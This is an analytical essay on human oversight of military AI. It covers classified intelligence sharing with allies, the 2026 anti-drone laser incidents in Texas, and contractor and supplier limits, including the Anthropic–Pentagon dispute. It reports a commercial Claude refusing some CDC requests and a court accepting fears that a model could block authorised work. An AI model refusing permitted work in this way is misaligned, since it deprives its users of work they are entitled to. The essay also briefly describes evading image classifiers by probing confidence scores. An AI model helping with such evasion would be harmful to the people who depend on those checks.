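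An inherited marking can also be too lax, because harmless items can reveal a secret when combined. In January 2018, a student noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. One soldier's run revealed very little, but thousands of runs together traced the perimeter. Strava didn't need AI to combine them. The 2009 order lets officials classify a compilation if it reveals a connection that deserves protection and that the separate items don't reveal.

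That rule depends on a person noticing the connection. A model might combine fuel deliveries, road closures and weather into an accurate forecast of a convoy's route. If the software gives each output the classification of its inputs, it will mark this forecast as unclassified, since every input was. Somebody also has to decide whether a model trained on secret images should itself be secret. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could extract passages of training text from a language model. A model that only puts boxes around vehicles surely reveals much less, though it may still reveal something.

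The reasons for a recommendation can also be more secret than the recommendation. Telling an ally where an enemy launcher is does little harm, because the enemy already knows its location, but protecting the method used to find it may matter more than destroying the launcher. During the Second World War, Britain read encrypted German and Italian messages about supply ships in the Mediterranean. It often sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy before attacking, so that the enemy would think the plane had found the ships.

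Secrecy complicates human oversight of AI. Annett and Giordano want overseers to understand and question a system's recommendations. To do that, an overseer has to know which sensor detected the target, what it picked up and how reliable it is, and those are the details agencies most want to hide.

### One alert, two overseers

Suppose a coalition radar plane detects a truck on the valley road and shares the truck's position over Link 16, the data link that kept failing around the *Gettysburg*. Everyone in the coalition sees a moving symbol, called a track, but not the radar echoes behind it. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that each radar system has to turn its echoes into confirmed targets before sharing them, and discards echoes it can't identify with confidence. Link 16 dates from a time when computers could not have handled the raw data.

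A US agency has also intercepted a radio call that seems to come from the truck. The intercept is Top Secret, belongs to a compartment and is marked NOFORN. The model matches the call to the radar track and calculates an 84% probability that the truck carries a rocket launcher. The full alert inherits all the intercept's markings, so a disclosure officer, who decides what allies may receive, releases a reduced version to the allied liaison officer.

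| Part of the alert | US approving commander | Allied liaison officer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and time | Yes | Yes |
| Radar track | Yes | Yes, on her own display |
| Label "hostile" and priority | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence of 84% | Yes | No |
| Intercepted call | In summary | No |
| List of the sources used | Yes | No |

She can check the coordinates against the positions of her country's troops, a map of schools and clinics, and her government's limits on the use of force. She may do this better than the US commander could, but she can't check whether the truck carries a launcher.

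An overseer who can't see a list of an alert's sources can't tell whether the alert contains new evidence or repeats evidence she already has. For example, her own display may show a truck exactly where the alert places it. She may take this as confirmation, but if the model took the position from the same radar track as her display, the two were bound to match.

The missing confidence figure also matters, because the liaison officer would receive the same coordinates and label even if the probability were much lower. If 1 truck in 20 on this road carries a launcher, and such a call is 100 times as likely from a truck with a launcher as from one without, the probability that this truck carries one is 84%. If the call were only 20 times as likely, the probability would be 51%.

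Now one of her country's patrols reports that the truck seems to be carrying farm machinery. If such a report is five times as likely when there is no launcher as when there is one, it lowers the probability of a launcher from 84% to 51%, or from 51% to 17%. She can't tell which applies, so she doesn't know how much her patrol's report should count. The US commander could work it out, but only if she passes the report to him.

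So the liaison officer oversees the risk to her own troops and compliance with her government's limits, but not the identification of the target. The coalition would mislead people if it claimed that officers from two countries had reviewed that identification. A fair test is whether she received anything that could have led her to refuse because the target was wrong.

Soldiers such as artillery crews often act on coordinates alone, usually without seeing the intelligence behind the target. This is a weak objection, because nobody counts a gun crew as an independent check on the target. A better objection is that an overseer can learn through experience to trust a source without knowing how it works.

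*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study that draws heavily on press reports, describes Task Force Dragon, a group of US, coalition and Ukrainian personnel in Wiesbaden, Germany. In May 2022, the task force began sending Ukrainian forces the coordinates and priority level of Russian targets, without the sources or methods. The first test was a single stationary target. Shortly afterwards, Ukraine used the same process to destroy several targets in a battle, and both the task force and the Ukrainian forces became faster. The case is about how people shared intelligence, regardless of what software helped them find the targets.

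Results like these give an overseer good reason to trust a typical set of coordinates. They are less help with the occasional wrong one, and they arrive only after the strikes. Mistakes may also be harder to see than successes, since a burning launcher is obvious on video but a burning farm truck may look much like a burning military one. A software update can also make all the earlier results out of date.

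The people who released the intelligence controlled what they disclosed but not how Ukraine used it, and they too could be missing information. In April 2022, on a routine call, US naval officers told Ukrainian officers that a ship in the Black Sea was the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine soon sank it without having told the Americans of any plan to do so. According to Jones, US officials were angry and worried that they had enabled the attack.

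Partial information can also precede a disaster. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s flying for the US-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside caused a far larger blast, which killed at least 70 civilians. No AI was involved. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that helped interview more than 100 survivors, raises limited access to information as a concern in its response to the official Dutch inquiry. It is hard to know whether the Dutch would have refused the target if they had known more.

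### Why agencies hide their reasons

Agencies have good reasons to keep many of these details secret. Jones points out that each disclosed report identifies a person or organisation that the United States is secretly watching, and that target can then take precautions. If the launcher's crew learns that its radio revealed its position, it will stop using the radio, and the coalition may not find the next launcher.

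Leaks can also get sources killed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, betrayed at least ten people whom the Soviet authorities then executed. The United States, like its allies, can fail to protect secrets. Byman lists Ames among several American failures, including Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of secret files, some allegedly from allies, and President Trump's disclosure of Israeli information about Syria. He also quotes the scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the least trusted member of a group generally determines the quality of what the others share. This counts against any remedy that simply gives more people access.

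AI gives agencies another reason for secrecy, because an enemy who knows what a model looks for can hide it or fake it. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that interference with military AI's data or models matters more once forces depend on it, although the AI isn't vulnerable in fundamentally new ways.

Even a confidence score can help an attacker. Someone who can submit pictures to a model and see its scores can alter an image repeatedly, keeping each change that lowers the score, until the model no longer recognises a launcher. Showing a liaison officer a few dozen alerts a day doesn't give anyone that kind of access. But if thousands of alerts leaked with their pictures and exact scores, an enemy could study which disguises had worked. A rough band, such as "high" or "moderate", would reveal less.

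The argument is much weaker where a classification marking protects nothing of value. A former senior US official told Byman that there was "wild overclassification" and that the country no longer knew which of its secrets mattered most. Overclassification also weakens security because more people need clearances to do their jobs, so more people could leak secrets. In the valley, the agency has a strong case for hiding the intercept and a reasonable one for hiding the exact score, but a poor one for refusing to tell one named officer whether confidence is high or moderate.

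### How long release takes

US guidance gives agencies seven working days to answer a request to share intelligence. One official told Byman that the process could take a day or a month, depending partly on how many agencies had to agree.

Wartime sharing is faster. Jones reports that by March 2022, intelligence reached Ukraine through a secure portal within 30 to 60 minutes of reaching US agencies. That is fast enough to target a supply depot, but a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel 20 to 40 kilometres in that time.

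The quickest release Jones describes took 15 minutes. Less than two days before Russia's invasion, senior US officials learned that the attack was about to begin and that Ukraine's foreign minister was still in the State Department building. They sent two colleagues out of the meeting to write a version he could see, and one of them got it approved and took it to him. This shows that much of the usual delay isn't inherent in the work. But the release required cabinet-level attention, which nobody can give to a thousand alerts a day.

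A 2025 thesis by Major Costinel-Viorel Dobre of the Romanian Air Force estimated that old sharing procedures and overclassification delayed responses to cyber incidents by 24 to 48 hours, according to Air University's *Converging Allies and Partner Data into the DAF Data Fabric*. Dobre credited "Torch", a system used by the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), with cutting delays in exchanging classified information by up to 50 to 60%. If that applied to the same delays, 10 to 24 hours would remain, which is plenty of time for an intruder in a network. These figures are one officer's estimates for space and cyber operations and do not measure delays in air strikes.

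NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) studied information sharing in air and space operations. Its public factsheet, *Information Sharing for Allied Air and Space Operations* (2025), attributes poor sharing to national caveats, meaning countries' unwillingness to share sensitive information, and to overly restrictive secrecy policies. It also lists improvised procedures for requesting information, a lack of standard data formats, and large differences in members' technology. Earlier studies had documented many of the same problems. The factsheet is good evidence that these problems persist, but it has no figures for how often sharing fails or how long it takes, and the full report is classified.

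Secrecy is only one of the difficulties in working with allies. In *Improving U.S. Cooperation with Allies and Partners*, an October 2025 report, Byman, Park and Jones also find problems in joint planning and arms sales. Releasing information faster won't help much if the allies have not planned the operation together.

### Summaries and rules agreed in advance

The oldest way to share secret information with allies is a sanitised summary. The writer of a secret report draws a "tearline" across the page and, below it, writes a version without the sensitive details that can be given to allies. Byman found that this gets some useful information across, but that it is often slow and gives only a partial picture.

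A summary of an AI alert could contain much more than coordinates. For the truck, it might read: "High confidence. Two independent sources, one of them the shared radar. Last observed four minutes ago." The liaison officer would then know that the match on her own display adds no new evidence and that the identification rests on a single source she can't see. She could reasonably ask for a drone to look first. An agency might still refuse to release the summary when there are few other things the hidden source could be, because an enemy who obtained it might guess that the source was a radio intercept.

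Another approach is to give allies different evidence that they are allowed to see. When Washington released intelligence around Russia's invasion of Ukraine, partners valued data they could observe far more than conclusions without supporting data, according to *Radical Transparency* (2024) by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Commercial satellite pictures, which anyone can buy, could often provide such data. But a picture of the truck would not show whether the radio call came from it. If the liaison officer approved the strike because of the picture, she would have checked different evidence from what the model's conclusion was based on.

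Allies can save time by agreeing beforehand which kinds of information to release. The US did roughly this for Ukraine. From April 2022, its rules allowed intelligence that helped Ukraine target Russian forces in the occupied Donbas and Crimea. They ruled out help with attacks on Russian territory, and the White House forbade sharing the locations of Russia's most senior leaders. Officials called the locations they sent "points of interest" rather than "targets". Clear categories let a junior officer release a location without asking Washington each time.

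Rules like these go out of date quickly. The United States changed its guidance or procedures for Ukraine in March, April and May 2022. The owner of the intelligence can also stop sharing it. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* notes that Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and later resumed it, and argues that Ukraine and its allies now know this can happen at any time. A coalition that relies on an ally's approval therefore needs a rule for when that ally stops receiving information, and the safest rule is never to treat that ally's silence as consent.

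The most direct remedy is to admit the liaison officer to the compartment. An Atlantic Council paper goes further and recommends removing NOFORN restrictions for all Five Eyes representatives who work inside US intelligence agencies. This would let a few trusted people check the reasoning. But if the liaison officer vetoed a strike because the intercept was weak, she might not be allowed to explain her decision to her own government. This access would also be hard to extend to every ally in a large coalition, let alone to the engineer at the software company.

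### Labels, filters and shared networks

Alerts may come too fast for people to review each one, so NATO has standards that let software apply release decisions. STANAG 4774 sets a common format for secrecy labels, which record whose rules apply, the level of secrecy, any further restrictions such as a list of permitted countries, and relevant dates. STANAG 4778 defines ways to attach the label to the data, if necessary with a digital signature that exposes tampering.

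With these labels, software can control access to each item instead of to a whole document or network. The truck's coordinates could go to everyone, the confidence band to approvers and liaison officers, and the intercept only to people in the compartment. This would be better than one marking for the entire alert.

But a label only records a decision that a person or a rule has made. If analysts mark everything NOFORN, software will withhold it all from allies more efficiently. Missing labels can also prevent sharing. A foreign officer told Byman that even after a four-star general orders everything released, someone in another office may see that a label is missing and block the release.

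A secrecy label also doesn't help anyone judge whether an alert is right. Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who is NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, raised this problem at a conference in May 2026. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reports that he wanted allies to know whose model produced a result, what data the model was trained on, what assumptions its makers documented and what level of confidence was good enough to act on. A label could include each of these details, but some of them could help an enemy fool the model.

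The two press accounts of the speech differ on how much Lynch asked for. Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) reports that he called for one common AI model. Breaking Defense quotes him as asking for "common AI model documentation", a far smaller request and a more realistic one for 32 countries that build or buy their own models.

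Armed forces use filters, also called guards, to move data between networks with different levels of secrecy. A filter inspects each message and lets through only what its rules permit. Filters work well for coordinates, because software can easily check a few numbers in a fixed format. They are much less reliable for the pictures and written explanations that overseers most need, because a phrase or a camera angle can give away the source.

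Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on military transformation, said on 25 November 2026 that the alliance had the technology but lacked the ability to share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. He suggested that AI could mask the sensitive parts so that allies received only what an operation required. Manual release already works poorly at the volumes that AI processes, as Byman notes.

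Even a good masking tool would make many mistakes at that scale. If it handled 10,000 alerts a day and wrongly released something in 1 out of 1,000, it would leak information 10 times a day. Its designers could make it more cautious, but allied overseers would then receive less information. One AI system would also control what people learn about the output of another. Someone with permission to see both the original and masked versions would have to check regularly what the tool had removed.

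Shared mission networks address a different problem, since allies' computers often can't connect at all. Early in the war in Afghanistan, coalition members relied largely on separate national networks, which the Afghan Mission Network linked from 2010. Federated Mission Networking, which grew out of it, gives NATO members and partners common standards for connecting their own networks in an operation. Dobre recommends enforcing these standards.

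NATO forces are building a newer network for the alliance's eastern flank. In a four-day experiment in Romania, US and allied personnel combined data from three radars by different manufacturers into one air picture without modifying the equipment, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*. Countries will share a common layer of data, but each will keep control of what it contributes. Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* recommends much the same arrangement for intelligence in the cloud.

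National control makes countries willing to join, but it also means that even with a better network, the liaison officer won't receive the intercept unless the agency that owns it agrees. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) warns that European members also depend too much on the United States for the infrastructure itself, though it still considers a NATO-wide approach the only viable one for now.

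None of these remedies resolves a case Lynch described to the conference. Two NATO members each have an AI model trained on their own country's images, and their reports to a NATO commander contradict each other. Suppose one report gives an 80% probability that the truck carries a launcher and the other gives 20%. The commander can't simply average them, because both models may have used the same radar track, and one may also have used a decisive source that the other lacked. He needs to know what evidence produced each figure, but both countries may be unwilling to show him.

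Each of the two countries could give a few trusted officers from the other access to its secrets and let them advise the commander. This might work for a decision about a bridge, where planners have days, but for a moving truck it would usually be quicker to send a drone and let everyone watch the video.

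## Civilian agencies and contractors in the loop

Sending up another drone to look at a target works only if everyone nearby with a weapon knows whose drone it is. In February 2026, US soldiers in Texas used a laser to destroy a drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The soldiers and the drone's operators had no common superior below the president.

### Separate heads and separate contracts

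A civilian agency acts under its own laws and answers to its own head. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying and manages the airspace, belongs to the Department of Transportation. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) quotes Scott Shtofman, a lawyer for a drone industry association, who said that the armed forces may act against drones to protect their bases and missions in the United States but have no general authority to police the skies. The military, CBP and the FAA can therefore all have lawful roles in the same airspace, and a general cannot order the FAA to clear it.

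A contractor's duties come from a contract, so a brigade commander who wants a software company's engineer to change a setting can't simply order her to do it. He has to go through a contracting officer, the official who can change what the government is buying. Since 2006, US military law has covered contractors who accompany the forces in contingency operations. A court-martial might therefore try an engineer for a crime in the field, but that doesn't let the commander direct her daily work.

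These overseers have no common superior, so they rely on agreements, duties to notify each other, and liaison staff in one another's headquarters. A liaison officer can pass on a warning within seconds, but only if her own organisation has told her what it is doing.

### Two laser shots in Texas

Around 11 February, CBP staff near Fort Bliss, an Army base at El Paso, fired an anti-drone laser at what they took for a drug cartel's drone. According to Shepardson (2026), in *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on anti-drone laser system near Mexico*, the FAA ordered a ten-day halt to all flights at the city's airport, but lifted it after about eight hours when the White House intervened. Shepardson dates the closure to 18 February, but other reports put it a week earlier.

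On 25 February soldiers shot down the CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. The news came out the next day, when three Democratic members of Congress protested, according to the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026).

| | El Paso | Fort Hancock |
|---|---|---|
| Who fired | CBP staff, reportedly with an Army laser on loan | Soldiers |
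| What they thought it was | A cartel's drone | A threatening drone in military airspace |
| What it was | Party balloons, by most accounts | A small CBP drone |
| What someone else knew | The FAA had not finished its safety review of the laser | CBP knew the drone was its own |
| Who reportedly heard nothing beforehand | The FAA | The military task force on the border |
| What the FAA did | Closed the city's airspace | Widened an existing flight restriction until 24 June |

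The evidence for these entries varies. The FAA, CBP and the Pentagon confirmed the second shot in a joint statement. They described the drone as "seemingly threatening" but did not say whose it was. US officials told Altman and Newdick that the drone belonged to CBP, and the three members of Congress said the same.

The claims about who failed to notify whom are less well supported. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that CBP launched its drone without notifying the task force, but gives no source. The claim that CBP fired near El Paso without coordinating with the FAA comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Associated Press without permission. Other unnamed people blamed the Pentagon for poor coordination with the FAA, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026). Transportation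 Secretary Sean Duffy, speaking on the record, defended the El Paso closure and said he did not think poor communication had caused the problems. The account of the balloons is also in some doubt, because the Associated Press reports that the first laser shot hit nothing.

Under the clearest notification rule, reported by the Associated Press, the armed forces must formally tell the FAA whenever they act against a drone in US airspace. That rule protects airliners, but there were none near Fort Hancock. The soldiers needed to hear from CBP, and DefenseScoop mentions no rule that required CBP to tell them. A phone call or a shared flight schedule would probably have prevented the accident without anyone giving up a secret.

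The El Paso closure also shows how a dispute between departments gets settled. The FAA could not give orders to the people with the laser, so it closed the airspace over a city of nearly 700,000 people. The two departments' chains of command meet only at the White House, so the dispute went there.

### What the laser decides and what people decide

People decided to fire both times, and the reports don't describe AI picking the targets. The laser's automated part is a safety system that prevents it from firing when an aircraft might be in danger. This reverses the usual on-the-loop arrangement, because a person starts the attack and the machine can stop it. Colonel Scott McLellan, deputy director of the Pentagon-led task force on drone defence, told DefenseScoop that "you almost have to force it to fire".

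On 7 and 8 March several agencies tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 and, according to defence officials, did no damage. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the laser would not fire. At one point it shut itself off, and the testers eventually worked out that it had picked up the signal of an unrelated aircraft approaching an airport in Albuquerque, miles away.

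That mistake is harmless on a test range, but at a base under attack it would remove a defence when it was needed. The safety system also seems to rely heavily on aircraft broadcasting their position. Shepardson reports that in April the FAA warned pilots to do so within five nautical miles of the Mexican border or "be impacted" by anti-drone technology. Most small drones carry no transmitter for this, so the system may protect an airliner much better than a friendly drone like CBP's. At Fort Hancock, the CBP drone's protection depended on what the soldiers knew.

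### The April agreement

On 10 April the FAA and the Pentagon signed a safety agreement after concluding that the laser, with proper controls, posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. The agreement allows anti-drone tools to be used under pre-approved conditions, which reduces the need for emergency closures, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). The task force declined to give DefenseScoop the text, so outsiders can't check the conditions.

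Approval in advance makes sense because an FAA official could hardly consider every drone. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about one every ten minutes, though few of those would justify a shot. But with advance approval, the FAA gives up its chance to object to a particular shot, when it might know about an ambulance helicopter that the conditions did not cover.

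The agreement also covers only one of the relationships that failed, the one between the military and the FAA. The Fort Hancock accident happened between the military and CBP. In its announcement, the FAA (2026) promises continued coordination with the Pentagon but mentions no duty for border officials to report their flights to the military, though an unpublished rule may exist. The flight restriction around Fort Hancock did include a workable channel for medical and rescue flights, which could enter if they contacted the air traffic centre in Albuquerque, which then coordinated with the task force.

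More organisations will need such channels. In late 2025 Congress allowed more law enforcement agencies, including some state and local ones, to take down drones if they have the training. Ten organisations would need 45 agreements to link every pair. A central coordinator would need only one agreement with each, but a federal task force can't give orders to a local sheriff.

### Work that contractors may not do

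The US Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines a function as "inherently governmental" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. A 2011 White House policy letter listed combat and the command of military forces as examples. A contractor therefore shouldn't approve the strike on the launcher or fly the munition into it.

The 1998 definition normally excludes gathering information and giving officials advice or recommendations. That exclusion covers most of what AI decision support does. A company can supply the software that marks possible launchers, and its analysts can study the video and tell the commander what they see, as long as an official makes the decision.

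Under the 2011 letter, agencies were to avoid relying so heavily on a contractor for advice that its work effectively pre-empted the official's decision. If a contractor wrote the software that ranked the plans in the Air Force experiments, the commander still formally made the decision. To have a real choice, he would need time to reject the top plan and some idea of the lower-ranked ones.

The confidence setting in the valley raises the same problem, because it determines how many doubtful launchers the Army will see. A government official makes that decision if the head of the targeting cell chooses the level and the engineer enters it, but a company employee makes it if the engineer chooses the level herself because users complained about false alarms. The general rules don't specify which settings matter enough to need an official's approval. A contract could list those settings and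 name an official who must approve each change.

### When a civilian becomes a lawful target

An enemy may lawfully attack soldiers at almost any time. Contractors generally count as civilians, and the 1977 protocol that requires attackers to verify their targets also protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The United States accepts the basic rule.

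In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published the best-known test of direct participation in hostilities, which has three requirements. The act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, such as damage to the enemy's military operations. It must cause that harm directly, either in one step or as an integral part of a particular operation. Its purpose must be to help one side at the other's expense.

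A contractor who steers the munition into the launcher clearly meets this test, even from an office thousands of kilometres away. The engineer who changed a general setting last month almost certainly doesn't, because designing and maintaining weapons is normally too remote from any particular attack. An engineer at the brigade's headquarters who adjusts the software during the strike so that it can pick out this launcher falls between the two, but she probably takes a direct part because she is contributing to a specific attack. The United States rejects parts of the Red Cross test and uses broader criteria, under which more support work could count.

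If an enemy captures contractors who officially accompany the armed forces, it must treat them as prisoners of war. But they lack a soldier's immunity for lawful acts of war, so the enemy could prosecute a contractor who had launched a munition. A data centre that runs targeting software may be a lawful target even if the technicians inside keep their protection from attack. The attacker would then have to weigh the technicians' likely deaths against the military gain.

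A civilian expert who sits beside the commander is a more useful overseer than one at company headquarters because she can explain a strange result before anyone acts on it. But sitting there also brings her closer to losing her civilian protection from attack, a risk she may never have agreed to.

### One update, many units

An engineer at head office can affect more strikes than one at the front, because a single update can reach every unit that uses the software. A failure in civilian security software shows how fast this can happen. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Some customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program still received the file, because the delay didn't apply to that type of update.

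The armed forces can reduce the danger by testing each version before they use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this process for Claude, a language model that the AI company Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon. Once Anthropic had handed over a finished model, it could not see the military's questions, change the model or shut it down. Any change required a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested before approving it for operations. This prevented sudden changes to the model, but it also prevented Anthropic from seeing the model's failures.

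OpenAI, a rival supplier, has a different arrangement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers, separate programs that check how people use the model. OpenAI can update these classifiers itself, so an update could block requests that had worked the day before, for every user at once, even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI presents this control as a safeguard, since it lets the company verify that the military respects its limits. Its account doesn't mention any military test of classifier updates, and testing the model alone would miss a faulty update, much as CrowdStrike's customers missed the faulty file.

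Releasing updates in stages would help. If three brigades got the new version a week early, the Army could compare their results with everyone else's. During that week, however, one brigade's software might mark a truck as a launcher while its neighbour's did not. Each alert would have to show which version produced it, or the two commanders might think the alerts differed because the evidence did.

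### Limits on what the buyer may do

Suppliers can also restrict use by contract. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept these two. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used to keep hostile suppliers out of sensitive systems.

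The Pentagon argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

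Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the military should make operational decisions. He wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei* that the company's two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, concerned broad areas of use and not particular operations. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates their rights.

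A prohibition that both sides know about before deployment limits the machine, whereas a phone call during an operation would let the company approve or refuse. The Pentagon is right to reject the phone call, because a company's duty manager would know little about the situation and have no public responsibility for the result. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions may have made its limits look more like a veto than a flat prohibition would have.

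The objection to the prohibition itself is weaker, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's limits are more binding than the speed and load limits that aircraft makers publish, which nobody calls a veto. A pilot can exceed the speed limit in an emergency and explain afterwards, while a commander who exceeded Anthropic's limits would put the government in breach of contract. The Pentagon could reasonably treat the warning about reliability as expert advice and still insist on deciding whether to take the risk.

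Restrictions that a company trains into a model are harder to work around than contract terms. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners later resolved the problem. In a military operation, a similar refusal could block a task that no one at the company had considered.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, two to one, a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared"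 that Anthropic might design Claude to block authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The appeals court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). This influence is real, but every company that trains a model has it, and testing before use is the obvious protection. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

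### A supplier's staff inside the operation

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's order. It too has a "red line" against directing autonomous weapons, but it accepted use for "all lawful purposes". The contract prohibits the model from independently directing such weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so the contract prohibits less than the red line does. OpenAI says later changes to the rules can't loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed.

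The company relies more on its technical controls. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, whereas the company's models run only in the cloud. That would rule out a drone that uses the model after losing its radio link. The argument is less convincing for a drone with a working link, because a model in a distant data centre could still send it targets.

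OpenAI also promises that cleared engineers will work alongside the military, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It doesn't say that they will approve anything. That would give them the kind of veto that Hegseth rejected, so they presumably watch and advise. Their clearances let them see secret problems that OpenAI otherwise couldn't, but secrecy rules may stop them from describing those problems to managers without clearances. They also work for a company that wants to keep its customer. To be useful overseers, they would need a government office where they could report faults without going through the unit or their employer.

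A supplier should have input before deployment and after a fault, but not during a strike. It knows best where its model fails, so it should disclose those failures and state which uses it hasn't tested. The armed forces should tell it what went wrong in the field. Moral limits would then have to come mostly from Congress and the Pentagon, which is uncomfortable while the main directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement. But limits set by suppliers are a poor substitute, because they no longer apply once the government changes supplier. OpenAI can end its contract if the military breaks the terms, but that remedy is slow. The Pentagon allowed 180 days when it decided to remove Claude from its own systems.

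## Allied operations: different rules, different machines, separate vetoes

An allied government that objects to a mission can pull its aircraft out with a phone call, while a software company that objects to how the Pentagon uses its product has to end a contract, which takes months. Coalition governments keep the power to withdraw because they answer to their own parliaments and courts for what their troops do, even when those troops take orders from a foreign commander.

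### Three ways to command a coalition

In an integrated command, officers from the member countries serve on one staff under one commander, as they do in NATO's permanent headquarters. In a lead-nation command, one country supplies the commander and most of the staff, and the others place forces under that country's command. Australia led the 1999 intervention in East Timor this way. Parallel commands have no single commander. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US general Norman Schwarzkopf commanded the American-led forces, the Saudi prince Khalid bin Sultan commanded the Arab ones, and a shared centre coordinated them.

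Many coalitions mix these arrangements. Even in NATO's integrated command, governments usually hand over only operational or tactical control of their forces and can take it back. The arrangement still greatly affects a targeting tool such as Maven.

| Command | Whose tool it is | Who can change its settings |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated staff | The alliance's | An alliance office, within rules that members agree |
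| Lead nation | The lead country's | The lead country |
| Parallel commands | Each country has its own | Each country, for its own tool only |

Suppose that after a bad strike, one member wants to raise the software's confidence threshold for marking a launcher from 70% to 90%. In an integrated command, that member has to persuade the others, who may think the higher setting would miss too many launchers. In a lead-nation command, the lead country can make the change the same night, or refuse. With parallel commands, the member can change its own tool at once, but its neighbour's tool still uses 70%, so the two commanders may see different targets on the same road.

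A shared tool could also apply different settings to different countries' weapons. For example, it could mark every truck it scores above 70% but offer the worried member's drones only those above 90%. Such restrictions on one country's forces are much older than AI.

### Caveats and the red card

A national caveat is a limit a country places on what its forces may do in a multinational operation. It may concern where they go, what they attack, which weapons they use or whose permission they need. In Afghanistan, for example, Germany kept most of its troops in the north and resisted requests to send them to the heavier fighting in the south. Governments declare some caveats in writing at the start, but commanders discover others only when their requests are refused.

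The "red card" is a national officer's power to withhold their country's forces from a task. The officer usually works in the coalition's operations centre, often with a legal adviser, and checks proposed tasks against national rules. A red card doesn't stop a strike if another country is willing to carry it out. In the valley, the liaison officer could keep her country's drones out of the attack on the launcher, but the US commander could still use an American one.

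National vetoes, or red cards, work even in an integrated command. In June 1999, Russian troops reached Pristina airport in Kosovo before NATO's did. The US general Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, ordered his subordinates to block the runways. The British general Mike Jackson, who led the NATO force in Kosovo, refused even though Clark was his superior in NATO, and London backed him. The forces were crewed and no AI was involved.

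Commanders dislike caveats because they slow operations and leave some allies with more of the danger. But many governments wouldn't send forces without them, and a red card holder gives the coalition an overseer whose career doesn't depend on the commander.

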